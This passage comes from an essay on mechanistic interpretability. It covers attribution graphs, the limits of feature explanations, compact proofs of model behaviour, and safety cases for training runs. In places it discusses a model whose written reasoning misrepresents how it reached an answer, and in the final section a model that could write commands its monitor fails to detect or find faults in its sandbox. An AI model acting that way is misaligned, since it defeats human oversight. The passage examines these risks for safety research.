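2. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add an *error node* that supplies the missing amount. Also freeze the attention, so that each token draws on the others exactly as it did in the original run. The features and error nodes together now produce exactly the original output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. These contributions add up. If a "Texas" feature received 6 from "Dallas", 2 from "state" and 1 from an error node, two-thirds of its input would have come from "Dallas".
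4. Remove the features that had little influence on the answer. This usually leaves about a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings.
6. Change some of the groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the finished graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model combines two steps of reasoning with a shortcut.

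The sixth step is the most convincing. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features that promotes capitals, the model completed the sentence with something else. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had predicted the effect of an intervention from their account of the mechanism, as Beer had when he cut the link between two interneurons.

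Some graphs show steps that occur well before the output they influence. While the model was writing a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before it began the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different second line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In a model that uses tools, such an early sign could give a monitor time to stop an action.

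### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those examples describe only a small part of what the model computes.

The features also reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder and about 11.5% for one trained on a small 18-layer model. People may not understand all of the other 78% or 88% either, because they may have labelled a feature wrongly. Small errors can also accumulate. When the transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs without error nodes, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test passages, though the test excluded the tokens that were easiest to predict.

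Freezing the attention hides some of the most interesting steps. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as choices, the model picked (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model will often write unusual text.

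Each graph covers one output token in one context. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the overall picture in a successful case usually becomes clear within one or two hours. A model working on a long task might write 100,000 tokens, and tracing them all at that rate would take 100,000 to 200,000 hours. The FAA spent about 200,000 hours certifying the Boeing 787. Reviewers could limit tracing to the tokens that matter if they had some way to identify them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source version of the software for models whose weights are public.

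### When a rewording changes the explanation

A useful explanation should still hold when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small public models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a rewording, and measured the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 with ten features in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

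The features of GPT-2, a 2019 model, came from a *sparse autoencoder*, which reconstructs a token's entire list of numbers instead of an MLP's output. They scored an average of 0.37 across the model's layers when a single word was replaced by a synonym. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, they scored 0.13, so only four or five of the 20 features remained. Other models scored higher, and the sparse autoencoder of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for rephrasing. In one example, rewording moved the main features from one sense of an ambiguous word to another, so a reviewer who relied on their labels would have approved a request that deserved refusal.

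The model may be partly to blame. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a faithful description of an erratic model should change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the features and the model directly. They enclosed the internal values for many rewordings in a continuous region, then used a verification tool of the kind developed for collision-avoidance networks to find a number δ such that

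largest difference between MLP(H) and its imitation ≤ δ for every H in the region.

For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers, enough that the researchers doubt the features can be meaningfully interpreted. A direct search for bad cases also found larger differences in those layers, so the growth is not only due to cautious proofs. Retraining one layer's features using the verifier's results cut the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 main features were guaranteed to remain active.

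Each guarantee covers a single layer. The tools cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer from examples. Rewording an input could produce values outside that region.

Reviewers can instead read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which takes minutes and needs no special tools. But this text, like the explanations from some driving systems, may not describe what determines the action. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less reliable. A safety argument that depends on such text may therefore weaken when the developer releases a new model.

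### How understanding shortens a proof

An explanation would be more valuable if it let someone prove something about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task small enough to check completely. They trained 151 tiny language models, each with one layer of attention and no MLP, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

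The models solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that receives the most. On average, attention is multiplied by about 3.44 for each increase of 1 in the number. If a model reads 10, 40, 37 and 22, then 40 receives 3.44³ ≈ 41 times as much attention as 37, or nearly 98% of the total. If the 37 were a 39, 40 would receive only about 77%.

There are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on all of them. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues showed that a model must be right about a sequence if it is right about every simpler sequence that combines the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. That leaves no more than about 64³ combinations of numbers to consider. The shortest proofs avoid going through even these by bounding parts of the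 calculation separately and assuming the worst for each. These are the average results for the 151 models:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, using knowledge of how they vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without that knowledge | 2 million | 34.9% |

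The last two rows show most clearly what understanding contributes, since their proofs take about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −1 and 1. Bounding the two parts separately gives a minimum of 0 − 11 = −11. Someone who knows that the second part varies mainly with y can first move the −y into the first part, where it cancels the y, and get the correct minimum of −1. Gross and colleagues used a version of this trick to raise the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

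Where people do not understand the models, the proof is longer or the guarantee weaker. The table that determines the models' attention is the product of several smaller tables, each close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder that looks like noise. In practice the remainders largely cancel, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so a short proof must assume that they combine in the worst way. If 100 errors of equal size have random signs, they typically add up to about ten times one error, but a proof that ignores the signs has to allow for 100 times one error. That allowance is ten times too large, and after three such steps it is 1,000 times too large. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the smaller tables separately, the guarantee was worthless. To avoid this they had to multiply the tables out in full, which made the proof longer.

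They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the noise doesn't accumulate. If so, even a good account of a large model's main mechanism might not lead to a usable proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded the work, has since proposed the similar goal of estimating a network's performance from its weights.

Researchers have made some progress with larger puzzles. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that others have used the method on networks trained for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations, and obtained meaningful guarantees that improved with more detailed explanations. The paper proposes building proofs from features similar to those of a cross-layer transcoder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a test of explanations,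 because an inaccurate explanation gives a poor bound and a complicated one gives a long proof. Both uses need a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. Such a statement is available for finding the largest of four numbers, but the owner of the apartment block has none for a polite and honest reply to a tenant.

### Comprehension at some levels

Some researchers think people should demand more understanding than they have now, but not complete understanding. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, accept that a system trained on vast amounts of data cannot be immediately comprehensible at every level, but they consider it reasonable to expect some comprehensibility at higher levels of abstraction, or within each level. They take biology as their model, where organisms are immensely complex but, they say, understandable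 at the right level.

The shorter *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), also by Erden and Faltings, calls for AI systems in which parts have separate functions and some parts switch others on. It compares this to the way genes control development in fruit flies. By changing the genetic pathways that regulate eye development, experimenters caused flies to grow eye-like structures on their wings. They could use an existing programme for building an eye without specifying what each cell should do.

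In nearly identical sentences, the longer paper calls such comprehensibility reasonable to "expect" and the shorter one calls it reasonable to "desire". The comparison with biology supports only the second claim for today's networks. Erden and Faltings say that these networks lack the organisation that makes organisms understandable, and Thompson's circuit and Beer's agent show that artificial evolution can also produce working systems without clear modules. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some encouraging evidence, because it uses separate circuits for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size, but nobody has shown that most of the model divides this way.

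Of their two alternatives, comprehension at a higher level is the middle requirement, while comprehension within each level is close to the strong one. The second works only if analysts can study a level without constantly needing details from the level below. Simon's nearly decomposable systems have that property by definition, but a trained network may not. Good understanding also doesn't make testing unnecessary, even in biology, where doctors know a great deal about how the heart works and still test heart drugs on patients.

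### Whether a trained network has a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a trained network must have a compact description. They point out that programmers can define an image-recognition network and its training in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain as compactly how it tells a cat from a dog.

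Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by how far each task can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write them down. Recognising objects or using language also takes many separate facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children often hold them. These facts come from the world, and a network that lacks them will perform worse. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but the units of a network each have their own role. They therefore recommend explaining the architecture, the training goal and the learning rule instead. Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained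 networks.

Their argument is strong against attempts to summarise everything a model has learned, but weaker against a request to explain one mechanism. No short text could contain all the facts in an encyclopaedia, but a page can explain how its index works. The Dallas experiment suggests a similar division, since the model holds many separate facts about states, yet replacing "Texas" with "California" was enough to make it name California's capital. A safety reviewer may need to understand how a model chooses whom to obey without needing a list of the facts it knows. Researchers have to find out case by case whether such a mechanism is compact.

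Explaining the learning process has difficulties too. Although they don't discuss Lillicrap and Kording, Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, in effect reply that learning is itself a complex dynamical system. Short rules can produce results that are hard to foresee. For example, start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply

x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 − x_n).

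After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996.

Stein and Raidl identify three sources of such difficulty in training. The result can depend strongly on how programmers choose the initial weights, and in one study test error differed by up to 12% depending on that choice. Throughout training, each weight's next change depends on the current values of the others. The result also depends on the training examples and their order. In another experiment, an invisible change to a single training image altered a network's answers for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, though they think a coarser level of description might help.

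Their evidence covers networks trained on labelled examples, and some of it concerns whole methods of choosing initial weights rather than tiny changes to one weight. Training can also be sensitive in its details and still produce regular outcomes. Gross and colleagues started their 151 models from different random weights, and all of them learned to attend to the larger numbers and copy the largest. If large models are similarly consistent about the mechanisms that matter for safety, knowing how they were trained could help people predict those mechanisms, though so far this hope is based on a very simple task.

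With a reliable theory of learning, the owner of the apartment block might understand from the training code why models tend to follow instructions. She still would not know whether this particular model will follow instructions hidden in a tenant's message.

### Working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop trying to explain large models from their smallest parts up. They regard these models as complex systems whose behaviour cannot usefully be reduced to a few simple mechanisms, and they consider the results of many years of work disappointing. They prefer to start with patterns of activity across the whole network. For example, researchers might compare a model's internal values when it writes true and false statements, find the overall difference, and then strengthen or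 weaken it.

This approach takes less work and can be applied to a large model immediately. But a pattern that separates true from false statements in one collection may separate something else in another, such as familiar statements from surprising ones, so people who use it have to run the same kinds of rewording and intervention tests as people who use features. The two approaches overlap, because Lindsey and colleagues could make sense of their graphs only after grouping small features into larger units.

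Defenders of interpretability disagree about what to aim for. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a specific safety problem, try simple methods first and measure whether they help. Thompson and Layzell had taken a similar view of their evolved circuit. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal of explaining networks thoroughly, partly because a real understanding of the mechanism should still apply in untested situations. He and others have trained language models in which most connections are zero, which have much smaller circuits.

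The pragmatic approach is easier to justify for a model already in use, because it can find a particular fault without explaining everything else. It provides less support for the claim that no serious fault remains. The ambitious approach could support that claim if it succeeded, but its clearest results come from small models. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the original network, rather than in a substitute made of features, do not yet work for the largest language models.

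### Safety cases for training runs

Developers can meanwhile offer a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Covering training makes sense because a model that learns to use tools has to use them during training, and could do harm before anyone has decided whether to release it.

The main claim of such a case might be that the model will cause no serious damage outside its test computers during training. Engineers could support it with evidence that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, that the computers are isolated, and that a monitor will stop prohibited commands. Suppose the model issues 10 million commands, one in a million is prohibited, and the monitor misses 1% of those. The expected number of prohibited commands is then ten, and if the misses are independent, the chance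 that at least one succeeds is about 10%. But the misses may well not be independent, because if the model has learned a way of writing commands that the monitor does not detect, all ten could succeed.

Inspecting the model's features would currently add little. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problems with their methods would justify only "a very modest update" in a safety case, because the methods could easily have missed something. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection would reveal such a mechanism one time in four. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. Finding something is much more useful, since the developer can then stop the run and investigate.

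The weights also change throughout the run, as they did in the F-15's networks, so a test of Monday's version may not apply to Friday's. Evidence about the isolation therefore stays valid longest, because the isolation consists of ordinary software and network equipment that engineers can check by conventional methods. Relying on isolation resembles run-time assurance, but the calculation for the car's brakes depended on knowing how fast the car could accelerate. No one knows a comparable limit on how well the next version of a model will find faults in the software that confines it.
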